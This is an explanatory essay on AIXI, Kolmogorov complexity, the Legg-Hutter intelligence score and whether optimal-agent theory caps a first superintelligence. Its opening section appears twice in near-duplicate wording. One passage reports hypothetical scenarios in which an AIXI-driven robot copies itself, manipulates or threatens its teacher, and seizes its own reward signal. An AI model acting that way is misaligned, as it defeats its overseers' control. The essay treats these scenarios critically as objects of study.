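# Can theories of optimal agents bound what a first superintelligence could do?

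## AIXI, its approximations and three kinds of bound

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that acts as well as possible, on average, in a world it knows nothing about beforehand. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, developed it in the early 2000s by combining two older theories. It uses Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, to assign probabilities when the true ones are unknown, and decision theory to choose the best action given those probabilities. The definition can be written as a one-line equation, but no computer can run it.

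People who write about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at almost everything, keep returning to AIXI because, unlike almost everything else in that discussion, it is defined exactly enough to prove theorems about. AIXI can't be built, and researchers dispute whether theorems about it limit what a real machine could do. To follow the dispute, readers need to know what AIXI is and which of several different claims a writer is making when they appeal to it.

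### The agent and its environment

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a series of cycles. In each cycle, the agent sends an action to the environment, which sends back an observation and a numerical reward. For a robot, the action might be the movement of a limb and the observation a camera image. For a chess player, the reward might stay at 0 until the end of the game and then be +1 or −1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime.

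Legg and Hutter (2007) give a small example in *Universal Intelligence*. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player doesn't know at the start whether the coins are fair. If they are, one head comes up half the time, so the best policy (the rule that picks the actions) is to guess 1 every time. If they are heavily biased, the best guess might be 0 or 2, and a good player would notice this after a while and switch. AIXI is a general answer to this kind of problem, where the agent has to act well while still working out which world it is in.

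The loop assumes that the agent stands outside the world and interacts with it only through the channel. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. A real computer is an embedded agent, which means it is part of the world it acts on and someone can unplug it.

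### Weighing worlds by simplicity

An agent that doesn't know its world needs some way to rank the candidates. AIXI ranks them by simplicity, and the measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. For a string of bits x, it is the length of the shortest program that prints x:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and U is the reference machine, the universal computer that all the programs are written for. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it, while a long random string has a high K because the shortest way to describe it is to write it out. Changing U changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. How much that number matters is a separate question.

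Solomonoff used this idea to define the universal prior. The prior probability of x is the probability that U's output starts with x when U is fed fair coin flips in place of a program. A particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2^−n, so each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight.

Legg and Hutter give the example of an IQ-test-style question that asks which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next value is 58. The universal prior gives the polynomial a smaller weight than the simpler rule because the polynomial takes more bits to write down. The weight is still above zero, so the polynomial remains a possible explanation if the next number turns out to be 58.

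In theory, this method predicts remarkably well. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) gives Solomonoff's main result for a sequence of bits. If some computable process μ generates the data, the predictions converge to the true probabilities, and the total expected squared error over the infinite sequence is at most ½ ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant. For a process with a 100-bit description, the bound is about 35 plus the constant. Hutter also points out that no comparable bound can hold for an agent that acts. A predictor that makes a mistake can try again on the next symbol, but an agent's mistake may be irreversible.

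### The equation, term by term

In its simplest form, AIXI picks its action in cycle k of a lifetime of m cycles like this:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. The expression is easiest to read from the right.

- **2^−ℓ(q)** is the weight of one candidate world, a program q that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards.
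- **Σ(q)** adds up these weights over every program that reproduces the whole history so far and also the stretch of future under consideration. A program that gets a single past observation wrong drops out. All of AIXI's learning happens in this step.
- **[rₖ + … + rₘ]** is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- **The alternating max and Σ** do the planning. Each Σ averages over what the environment might send back, and each max picks the best action at that point. They have to alternate because the agent will choose its later actions after seeing the results of its earlier ones, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's.
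- **arg max** at the far left means that AIXI outputs the best action itself, where a plain max would give only its value.

For example, suppose only three programs exist. A 2-bit program gives a reward of 1 for going left and nothing for going right. A 3-bit program and a 5-bit program both give 1 for going right and nothing for going left. The program that rewards going left has weight 2^−2 = 0.25, while the two that reward going right have a combined weight of 2^−3 + 2^−5 = 0.156. AIXI therefore goes left, even though more programs reward going right.

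If the reward arrives, only the 2-bit program fits what AIXI has observed, and AIXI goes left from then on. If no reward arrives, the observation rules that program out, its weight of 0.25 drops to zero, and AIXI switches to the right. AIXI still can't tell the 3-bit world from the 5-bit one (the odds are now four to one for the 3-bit world), but it doesn't need to, because both reward going right.

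If AIXI's lifetime is two cycles, the calculation also includes the planning terms. Going left first is worth 0.25 × 2 if the 2-bit world is real, plus 0.156 × 1 if it isn't, because AIXI corrects itself in the second cycle, for a total of 0.656. Going right first is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.156 × 2 = 0.563. AIXI therefore still goes left first, and the sum already includes the value of what the first move reveals. AIXI has no separate rule for exploring and does so when the information is likely to increase its reward.

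If the 3-bit world is the real one, AIXI wastes its first move, and a stupid agent that always goes right beats it.

### The Legg-Hutter score

So AIXI isn't best in every world. It is best on a weighted average over worlds, and Legg and Hutter turned that average into a measure of intelligence for any agent whatsoever. Write V(π, μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, where every environment keeps the total at or below 1. The score is

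Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

with the sum running over all computable environments. In the toy case with a single cycle to live, going left scores 0.25 and going right scores 0.156.

Its rankings can look odd at first. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment and badly everywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and picks the best-looking action 90% of the time, scores higher, because nearly every environment has some regularity that such a learner can exploit. Nobody knows where humans would rank, but Legg and Hutter suspect that they might not do as well as some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

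AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter say the measure grew out of an earlier ordering of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. The proof that AIXI scores highest doesn't show that this is the measure to care about.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

To compute the sum over programs, a computer would have to find every program that reproduces the history so far. It could start them all, and some would soon print the right history or a wrong one. Others would still be running after a billion steps, and no general method can tell which of those will eventually print the right history and which never will. This is the halting problem, and more hardware doesn't help with it.

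Waiting still helps, because each matching program adds its weight and moves the running total closer to the true value. But predictions need ratios of these totals, and when the numerator and denominator rise at different speeds, the ratio can move away from the right answer before it comes back. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes an algorithm that converges to the right probability in the limit but isn't guaranteed to get closer at each step.

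Choosing actions adds to the difficulty. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI, as Hutter first defined it, cannot be computed even in this weak sense. One reason is that when two actions have exactly the same value, a computer refining its estimates may keep switching between them and never settle. The other is that, for an agent with no fixed lifespan, the original formula conditions on the agent surviving forever. Leike and Hutter avoided both problems by rewriting the formula for value and accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. Given unlimited time, an ordinary computer could converge on the resulting agent, but nobody would ever know when its current answer had become good enough to use.

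Planning is another obstacle. With two possible actions and two possible responses per cycle, the tree of futures over 50 cycles has 4^50 branches, about 10^30. Legg and Hutter concede that even if K were computable, calculating the expectations would be infeasible in practice.

### What "approximation" can mean

Nobody can run AIXI, so arguments about real machines tend to rely on its approximations, but people use "approximation" for largely unrelated things.

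Some approximations of AIXI are algorithms derived from its equation. The best known, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the sum over all programs with a method from data compression, and the full tree of futures with a search that samples the promising branches. Another, AIXItl, limits the running time and length of the programs. The derivation alone doesn't establish how closely such an algorithm's behaviour follows AIXI's.

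Other writers use "approximation" to mean any agent whose behaviour is provably near-optimal, however it was designed. Leike and Hutter's ε-optimal agent is a clear example. Only its expected reward has to be close to AIXI's. If two actions differ in value by less than ε, the agent may take one and AIXI the other, however different the actions are.

The loosest use of "approximation" covers any capable system. Hutter wrote in his 2012 overview that the theory lets researchers regard existing approaches to AI as "effective approximations". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, suggests more specifically that training a large language model to predict internet-scale text can count as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression. This is partly right, because predicting text well and compressing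 it well are nearly the same task. But Genewein and colleagues describe the case they build on this idea as neither complete nor conclusive, and nobody has proved how far any such model is from AIXI, so a language model approximates AIXI only in the loose sense.

### Ceilings, floors and predictions of behaviour

Someone who accepts all of this mathematics might want to draw any of three conclusions about a real superintelligence. Evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

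A ceiling is a limit that no agent, or no agent of some stated class, can exceed. Genewein and colleagues use AIXI this way when they write that superintelligence "can be bounded from above". No agent has a higher Legg-Hutter score than AIXI, not even a machine built on mathematics that nobody has thought of yet. But that score is an average across environments, so an agent can still beat AIXI in some of them, as the stupid agent that always goes right does in two of the three toy worlds.

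A floor is a level of performance known to be reachable because a specified algorithm reaches it. Hutter's overview reports that MC-AIXI-CTW learned to play noughts and crosses, simplified poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. This shows that one general learner can learn all three games, though that is a very low floor for a superintelligence. One working example is enough to establish a floor, whereas a ceiling needs a proof about every possible agent. AIXI itself can't supply a floor because nobody can run it.

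A behavioural prediction is the claim that a capable real agent will act as a theorem says the ideal agent acts. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot controlled by AIXI and released into society. He guesses that it would improve itself, probably make copies of itself if they served its goals, and manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. Yudkowsky (2015), an early writer on the dangers of AI, likewise uses AIXI to illustrate an agent that seizes control of its own reward signal. A forecast about a real machine based on these examples assumes both that AIXI would behave this way and that the real machine would behave like AIXI. Hutter calls many of the questions about AIXI's behaviour "essentially unexplored".

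I think the second step is where the most care is needed, and a high score won't supply it.

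## AIXI, its approximations and three kinds of bound

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that acts as well as possible, on average, in a world it knows nothing about beforehand. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed it in the early 2000s by combining decision theory, which identifies the best action when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of induction, which provides a way to assign probabilities when they are unknown. AIXI can be written as a one-line equation, but no computer can run it.

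People who write about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at almost everything, keep returning to AIXI because it is one of the very few ideas in that discussion exact enough to prove theorems about. They disagree about whether theorems about AIXI, which nobody can build, limit what a machine that could be built might do. To follow the dispute, readers need to know what AIXI is and which of several different claims a writer is making when they appeal to it.

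### The agent and its environment

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a series of cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. For a robot, the action might be moving a limb and the observation a camera image. For a chess player, the reward might stay at 0 until the end of the game and then be +1 or −1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime.

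*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a game in which two 50-cent coins are tossed and the player guesses, before they settle, whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, so the best policy (the rule that picks the actions) is to always guess 1. If they are heavily biased, the best guess might be 0 or 2. The player doesn't know at the start which coins are being used, but a good player would notice a heavy bias after a while and switch. AIXI is a general answer to this kind of problem, where the agent has to act well while still working out which world it is in.

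The loop assumes that the agent stands outside the world and interacts with it only through the channel. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. A real computer is an embedded agent, part of the world it acts on, so somebody can unplug it.

### Weighing worlds by simplicity

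An agent that doesn't know its world needs some way to rank the candidates. AIXI ranks them by simplicity, and the measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. For a string of bits x, it is the length of the shortest program that prints x:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and U is the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it, while a long random string has a high K because the shortest way to describe it is to write it out. Changing U changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines.

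Solomonoff turned this idea into a set of probabilities, the universal prior. If U is fed fair coin flips in place of a program, the prior probability of x is the probability that U's output starts with x. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n, so each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the idea with an IQ-test question that asks what number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next value is 58. The universal prior keeps the polynomial as a possibility in case the next number is 58, but gives it a smaller weight than the simpler rule because it takes more bits to write down.

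In theory, this method predicts remarkably well. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives Solomonoff's main result for a sequence of bits. If some computable process μ generates the data, the predictions converge to the true probabilities, and the expected squared error, summed over the infinite sequence, is at most ½ ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant. For a process with a 100-bit description, the bound is about 35 plus the constant. Hutter also points out that no comparable bound can hold for an agent that acts, because its mistakes may be irreversible, while a predictor can try again on the next symbol.

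### The equation, term by term

In its simplest form, AIXI picks its action in cycle k of a lifetime of m cycles like this:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and the expression is easiest to read from the right. The term 2^−ℓ(q) is the weight of one candidate world, a program q that takes actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. The sum Σ(q) adds up these weights over every program that reproduces both the whole history so far and the stretch of future under consideration. AIXI learns entirely through this sum, which excludes any program that gets even one past observation wrong.

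The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The alternating max and Σ in front of it represent the agent's planning. Each Σ averages over what the environment might send back, and each max picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent will choose its later actions after seeing the results of its earlier ones, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's. The arg max at the far left means that AIXI outputs the best action rather than that action's value, which is what a max would give.

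For example, suppose only three programs exist. A 2-bit program gives a reward of 1 for going left and nothing for going right. A 3-bit program and a 5-bit program both give 1 for going right and nothing for going left. The 2-bit program has weight 2^−2 = 0.25, while the other two have a combined weight of 2^−3 + 2^−5 ≈ 0.156. AIXI therefore goes left, even though more programs reward going right.

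If the reward arrives, only the 2-bit program fits the observation, and AIXI goes left from then on. If no reward arrives, that program is ruled out along with its weight of 0.25, and AIXI switches to going right. It still can't tell whether it is in the 3-bit world or the 5-bit one (the odds are now four to one in favor of the 3-bit world), but this doesn't affect its choice because both reward going right.

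When AIXI has two cycles to live, it also plans for the second. Going left first is worth 0.25 × 2 for the 2-bit world plus 0.156 × 1 for the other two, where AIXI corrects itself in the second cycle, for a total of 0.656. Going right first is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.156 × 2 = 0.563, so AIXI still goes left. These totals already include the value of what the first move reveals, so AIXI explores when the information is likely to increase its reward, without a separate rule for exploring.

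If the 3-bit world is the real one, AIXI wastes its first move, and an agent that always goes right beats it.

### The Legg-Hutter score

So AIXI isn't best in every world. It is best on a weighted average over worlds, and Legg and Hutter turned that average into a measure of intelligence for any agent whatsoever. Write V(π, μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, where every environment keeps the total at or below 1. The score is

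Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

with the sum running over all computable environments. In the toy case with a single cycle to live, going left scores 0.25 and going right scores 0.156.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment and badly everywhere else. A crude learner can score higher by keeping a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed, and picking the action that looks best 90% of the time. It scores higher because nearly every environment has some regularity it can exploit. Nobody knows how humans would score. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score much above some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is devoted to processing input from the human senses.

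AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. This is unsurprising, because they acknowledge that the measure grew out of an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. The mathematics guarantees AIXI's top score, but not that this measure is the one to care about.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

To compute AIXI's sum over programs, a computer would have to find every program that reproduces the history so far. It can start them all and wait. Some will soon print the right history or a wrong one, but others will still be running after a billion steps, and any of those might print the right history on the next step or never. No general method can distinguish the programs that will eventually print it from those that never will. This is the halting problem, and more hardware doesn't solve it.

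Each program that matches adds its weight to a running total, so the total only rises towards the true value. But predictions need ratios of these totals, and if the numerator and denominator rise at different speeds, the ratio can move away from the right answer before it comes back. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that there is an algorithm that converges to the right probability in the limit, but it isn't guaranteed to get closer at each step.

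Choosing actions makes the problem harder. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI in its default form can't be computed even in this weak sense. One reason is that when two actions have exactly the same value, a computer that keeps refining its estimates may switch between them forever, even though either would do. The other is that, for an agent with no fixed lifespan, the original formula conditions on the agent surviving forever. Leike and Hutter avoided both problems by rewriting the formula for value and accepting any action within a small margin ε of the best. Given unlimited time, an ordinary computer could converge on the resulting agent, but nobody would ever know when its current answer had become good enough to use.

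Planning is also a problem, because with two possible actions and two possible responses per cycle, the tree of futures over 50 cycles has 4^50 branches, about 10^30. Legg and Hutter concede that even if K were computable, calculating the expectations would be infeasible in practice.

### What "approximation" can mean

Nobody can run AIXI, so arguments about real machines tend to rely on approximations of it. People use the word "approximation" for largely unrelated things.

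Some approximations are algorithms derived from AIXI's equation. The example Hutter emphasises most is MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces the sum over all programs with a method from data compression, and the full tree of futures with a search that samples the promising branches. Another is AIXItl, which limits the running time and length of the programs. The fact that an algorithm was derived from AIXI doesn't by itself show how closely its behaviour follows AIXI's.

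Other writers use "approximation" to mean an agent whose behaviour is provably near-optimal, however it was derived. Leike and Hutter's ε-optimal agent is a clear example. Even then, only the expected reward is guaranteed to be close to AIXI's. If two actions differ in value by less than ε, the near-optimal agent may take one and AIXI the other, however different the actions are.

In its loosest use, "approximation of AIXI" covers any capable system. Hutter wrote in his 2012 overview that the theory lets researchers regard existing approaches to AI as "effective approximations". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, suggests more specifically that training a large language model to predict internet-scale text can count as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression. The suggestion has some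 merit, because predicting text well and compressing it well are nearly the same task. But that similarity cannot be used to measure how far any such model is from AIXI, so language models approximate AIXI only in the loose sense. Genewein and colleagues describe the case they build on the idea as neither complete nor conclusive.

### Ceilings, floors and predictions of behaviour

Someone who accepts all of this mathematics might want to draw any of three conclusions about a real superintelligence, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

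A ceiling is a limit that no agent, or no agent of some stated class, can exceed. Genewein and colleagues use AIXI this way when they write that superintelligence "can be bounded from above". No agent, including any machine that rests on mathematics nobody has thought of yet, has a higher Legg-Hutter score than AIXI. But the limit applies only to an agent's average score across worlds. The stupid agent that always goes right beats AIXI in two of the three toy worlds, which is consistent with the theorem.

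A floor is a level of performance known to be reachable because a specified algorithm reaches it. Hutter reports that MC-AIXI-CTW learned to play noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. This shows that a single general learner can learn all three games, though that is a very low floor for a superintelligence. Establishing a floor takes only one working example, whereas a ceiling requires a proof about every possible agent. AIXI itself can't establish a floor because nobody can run it.

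A behavioural prediction is the claim that a capable real agent will act as the ideal agent provably acts. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, free to act in society. He guesses that it would improve itself, probably copy itself if that served its goals, and manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. Yudkowsky (2015), an early writer on the dangers of AI, likewise uses AIXI to illustrate an agent that seizes control of its own reward signal. For these examples to predict what a real machine would do, AIXI would have to behave as described, and the real machine would have to behave like AIXI. Hutter calls many of the questions about AIXI's behaviour "essentially unexplored".

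That second step needs the most care, because a high score isn't enough to establish it. If the shortest description of our world takes 1,000 bits, an agent's behavior in it can change its Legg-Hutter score by at most 2^−1000. A machine could therefore match AIXI's score to 300 decimal places and still behave completely differently from AIXI in our world.

### The first superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues reserve the term AGI, artificial general intelligence, for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Their informal standard for superintelligence is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. It must do this in virtually every field, which excludes specialists such as AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold,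 which predicts the shapes of proteins. The standard limits the experts to 2010 technology because, with unlimited tools, they could spend the decade building a superintelligence and then use it to solve the problem.

Nobody could run this contest, which is meant to illustrate the idea. It sets a standard relative to people, while AIXI is the upper end of a scale defined without reference to them, and neither definition implies that the two are close. The first superintelligence is the first system to pass the human standard, using whatever method worked first on the hardware its developers had. Similarly, the first car to outrun a horse was far from the fastest car possible, and its makers had no reason to wait until it was. Genewein and colleagues rank AIXI above their own notion of superintelligence in both data efficiency and general ability, and write that the fundamental limits "may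 leave quite some slack" compared with the practical limits of real systems.

It is hard to say how far below AIXI the first superintelligence would score, because nobody can compute the score of AIXI or of anything else. The gap could still be enormous on the day that machine arrives. Perhaps a machine better at research than an entire scientific field would soon redesign itself and close most of the gap, but that is a claim about its successors and how quickly they follow.

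## The view that the ideal agent sets a ceiling for every superintelligence

The first superintelligence may fall far short of AIXI, but some researchers hold that neither it nor any other machine can ever surpass AIXI. If they are right, this is unusually solid knowledge about a technology that doesn't exist yet, because it doesn't depend on guessing how the technology will work.

### Approaching superintelligence from above

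Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to reduce uncertainty about superintelligence. Forecasters can extrapolate from today's systems, at the risk that superintelligence will be very different, or they can start from the theoretical limit and work down. A trend in the performance of neural networks may stop mattering once somebody finds a better method, whereas a limit on every agent applies to the better method too. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern combustion engine. But thermodynamics does limit the efficiency of every heat engine, including those nobody has designed, and supporters of this view want a similar limit for every superintelligence.

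The limit applies to our world only if our world is computable, because AIXI considers only computable environments. Genewein and colleagues assume that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. On that assumption, the environments include laboratories, stock markets and whole societies, since people are physical processes too. Most researchers accept the assumption, though the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that understanding consciousness may require physics that no computer can simulate.

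Genewein and colleagues list several fundamental physical and mathematical limits on superintelligence, but concede that it's hard to tell from these whether it could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. AIXI is supposed to set a more abstract limit, on how well any system can learn and decide from the evidence it has.

### Perfect play

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, argues that intelligence has an upper limit in some worlds. He considers a world that consists only of noughts and crosses, where the goal is to win or, failing that, to draw. A child can learn the optimal strategy, and no agent can play more intelligently than that. A superintelligence would therefore play no better than the child, and making it a billion times faster would only let it move sooner.

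Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. The search is far too long for any real computer. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. Chess programs can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without ever reaching it. He thinks real machines can likewise approach AIXI's top Legg-Hutter score but never reach it, since nobody can run AIXI. At face value, he writes, this would rule out an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which intelligent machines build ever more intelligent ones.

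Hutter doubts that the upper bound should be taken at face value, because changing the scale can turn a bounded score into an unbounded one. If perfect play counts as 1 and a program's intelligence is I, then 1/(1 − I) is 10 for a program at 0.9, 1,000 for a program at 0.999, and infinite at perfection, even though the programs play exactly as before. He finds the original scale more plausible for chess, but allows that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead in score might decide which of them survives. He also doubts that humans are already close to the top of the scale, but says he can't rule it out.

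Legg and Hutter cap the total reward from any environment at 1 and give the environments weights that add up to no more than 1. No agent can therefore score above 1, and this limit doesn't depend on AIXI. Because the scoring rules guarantee a limit, we can't infer from its existence how far above human level an agent could score.

The chess example has another weakness. Perfect play secures the best result that a player can force against any opponent. In a drawn position, a perfect player treats all drawing moves as equally good and would settle for a draw, while a player who sets traps may beat a weak opponent. So even where an optimal strategy exists, another player can do better against some of the opponents it meets. A more useful ceiling would set a numerical limit on how far a real machine could outperform the ideal on real-world data. Mathematicians have proved a theorem of this kind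 for prediction.

### A limit on prediction

A predictor reads a sequence one symbol at a time and gives a probability to each possible next symbol. Language models do this with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard penalty is log-loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that came up. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and zero for 1. The probability q(x) that a predictor q gives to a whole sequence x is the product of the probabilities it gave to each symbol in x, so its total loss on x is −log₂ q(x).

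The universal prior can be written as a weighted average of every predictor that a program can compute. In this form it is the universal mixture, M:

M(x) = Σ(q) 2^−K(q) · q(x)

Here K(q) is the length of the shortest program that computes q's predictions. AIXI uses a version of M that also takes actions as input. No term in the sum is negative, so deleting all the terms except one can't make the total larger. This leaves

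M(x) ≥ 2^−K(q) · q(x)

Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

loss of M ≤ loss of q + K(q)

So q's total lead over M is at most K(q) bits, however long the sequence is. Mathematicians call this inequality dominance, and *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) describes it as the most important property of such a mixture.

An investment fund works in a similar way if it divides its money among all possible traders on the first day and never moves it again. Suppose trader q receives 1/1,024 of the money, the share that goes with a 10-bit program. The fund owns q's account, so it always has at least 1/1,024 of what it would have had if it had given q everything. The manager doesn't need to know which trader will do well or how any of them trade.

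For example, suppose a 10-bit program predicts some sequence perfectly. Its loss is zero, so M's loss over the infinite sequence is at most 10 bits. M loses at least 1 bit whenever it gives the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so it can do this at most ten times.

The proof assumes only that a program computes q's predictions. The program could be anything, such as a neural network or a simulation of a human brain, and it doesn't have to reason about probabilities in anything like the way M does. The inequality also holds for every sequence, whatever produced it. It is the firmest ceiling the theory offers for a first superintelligence of unknown design.

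A limit relative to M is interesting partly because no other predictor does much better overall. Hutter shows that replacing M's weights with any others that a short program can compute would improve the guarantee by at most a constant. He also notes that, for most sources, every predictor must make a number of errors roughly proportional to the source's complexity.

For example, some sequences begin with 100 arbitrary bits and continue with zeros forever. Across all such sequences, each of the first 100 bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever bits came before it. Any predictor, including a superintelligence, therefore gets 50 of them wrong on average. M makes at most about 100 errors, plus a small overhead, on any one of these sequences. Genewein and colleagues rely on results of this kind when they write that the theory of AIXI precisely characterises the greatest possible data efficiency,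 which is how much a system can learn from a given amount of evidence.

### Trained models

The limit loosens as K(q) grows, and for a modern AI system K(q) could be large enough to make the limit useless. For example, a trillion weights stored at about 10 bits each take up 10^13 bits. If no shorter description of the weights exists, dominance allows the model to beat M by one bit per token for ten trillion tokens. Reading that much text at five tokens a second, without sleeping, would take about 63,000 years.

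The comparison is flawed because the model has already been trained on a large body of text, while the mixture M has been given no data. The model starts ahead because M still has to learn English. Genewein and colleagues make a related point about AIXI. They write that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, its proper counterpart is a network's architecture together with its training algorithm. Anyone comparing AIXI with a trained model must first condition AIXI on the same training data.

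Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, show how much this matters with a sequence that repeats the same picture forever. The picture is 512 by 512 pixels of random colour. Describing it takes about 6.3 million bits, so the ordinary bound allows M to lose about that much. But nearly all of the loss comes from the first copy. M's total loss on all later copies is at most a constant that doesn't depend on how complex the picture is.

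The same method applies to a trained model. Let d be the training data, and let T be the training program, including the network's architecture, the optimiser that adjusts the weights, and the random seed. Running T on d produces the trained model. Let q(y) be the probability this model assigns to a later text y. The question is how much better than M the model can predict y when M is also given d.

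To answer it, construct a comparison predictor, r. While r reads the training data, it makes exactly the same predictions as M. At the end of the data, it runs T on everything it has read and uses the resulting model from then on. The probability that r gives to the training data followed by the new text is therefore

r(dy) = M(d) · q(y)

The description of r is short. It consists of T, the length of d (so that r knows when to switch), and a few lines of code to join the two stages. It doesn't have to include the 10^13 bits of weights, because r works them out again from the data. Since r is one of the predictors in the mixture, dominance applies to it:

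M(dy) ≥ 2^−K(r) · M(d) · q(y)

Dividing both sides by M(d) leaves, on the left, the probability that M gives to y after reading d:

M(y | d) ≥ 2^−K(r) · q(y)

M(d) cancels out because r makes the same predictions as M during training. The trained model's total lead over M on all later data is therefore at most K(r) bits, roughly the length of the training program.

The proof requires r to be in the mixture, but this isn't obvious, because no program can compute M exactly and so none can compute r exactly either. The mathematician Leonid Levin had already solved this problem by slightly enlarging the mixture to include predictors whose probabilities a program can approach from below without knowing how close it has come. Both M and r are predictors of this sort.

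Chernov and colleagues used the same device to prove a more general result. They showed that a predictor's lead after the data d is at most

K(q | d) + K(length of d) + a constant

where K(q | d) is the length of the shortest program that produces q when it has d as input. In their proof, the comparison predictor copies M on the past data and then switches to a weighted mixture of all possible continuations, where the proof above switches to a single trained model. They have in mind the true source of the data, but nothing in the argument requires q to be true. For a trained model, K(q | d) is at most about the length of T. The other term is tiny, since even a length of 10^14 symbols takes only about 60 bits to write down.

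Suppose the training program is 1 megabyte long, or 8 million bits. The trained model could then beat M by one bit per token for 8 million tokens, or about sixty novels, after which it could extend its lead no further. Averaged over 8 billion tokens, its lead could be at most a thousandth of a bit per token. This lowers the ceiling from 10^13 bits to 8 million, a factor of more than a million. The true figure is probably lower still, because K is the length of the shortest possible version of the program, and programmers don't write code to be as short as possible.

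The argument also covers machines that improve themselves. Suppose the 1-megabyte program trains a model, the model writes a better training program, and the process continues for a thousand generations. The last model may look nothing like the first, but it still has a short description: run the original program on the data and stop at generation 1,000. Its lead over M is therefore limited to about 8 million bits. This strengthens Hutter's argument about intelligence explosions, at least for prediction. Self-improvement could make an enormous difference to a machine with limited computing time, but it can't take that machine much further ahead of a mixture with unlimited computing time.

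### How much the limit leaves open

None of this holds unless M receives all the data the machine received, including ratings from human trainers and the results of any experiments the machine ran. If a company trains a model on private records that M never gets, the model's lead can be as large as the amount of information in those records. The theorem limits what a superintelligence could extract from its evidence, but not how much evidence it could gather.

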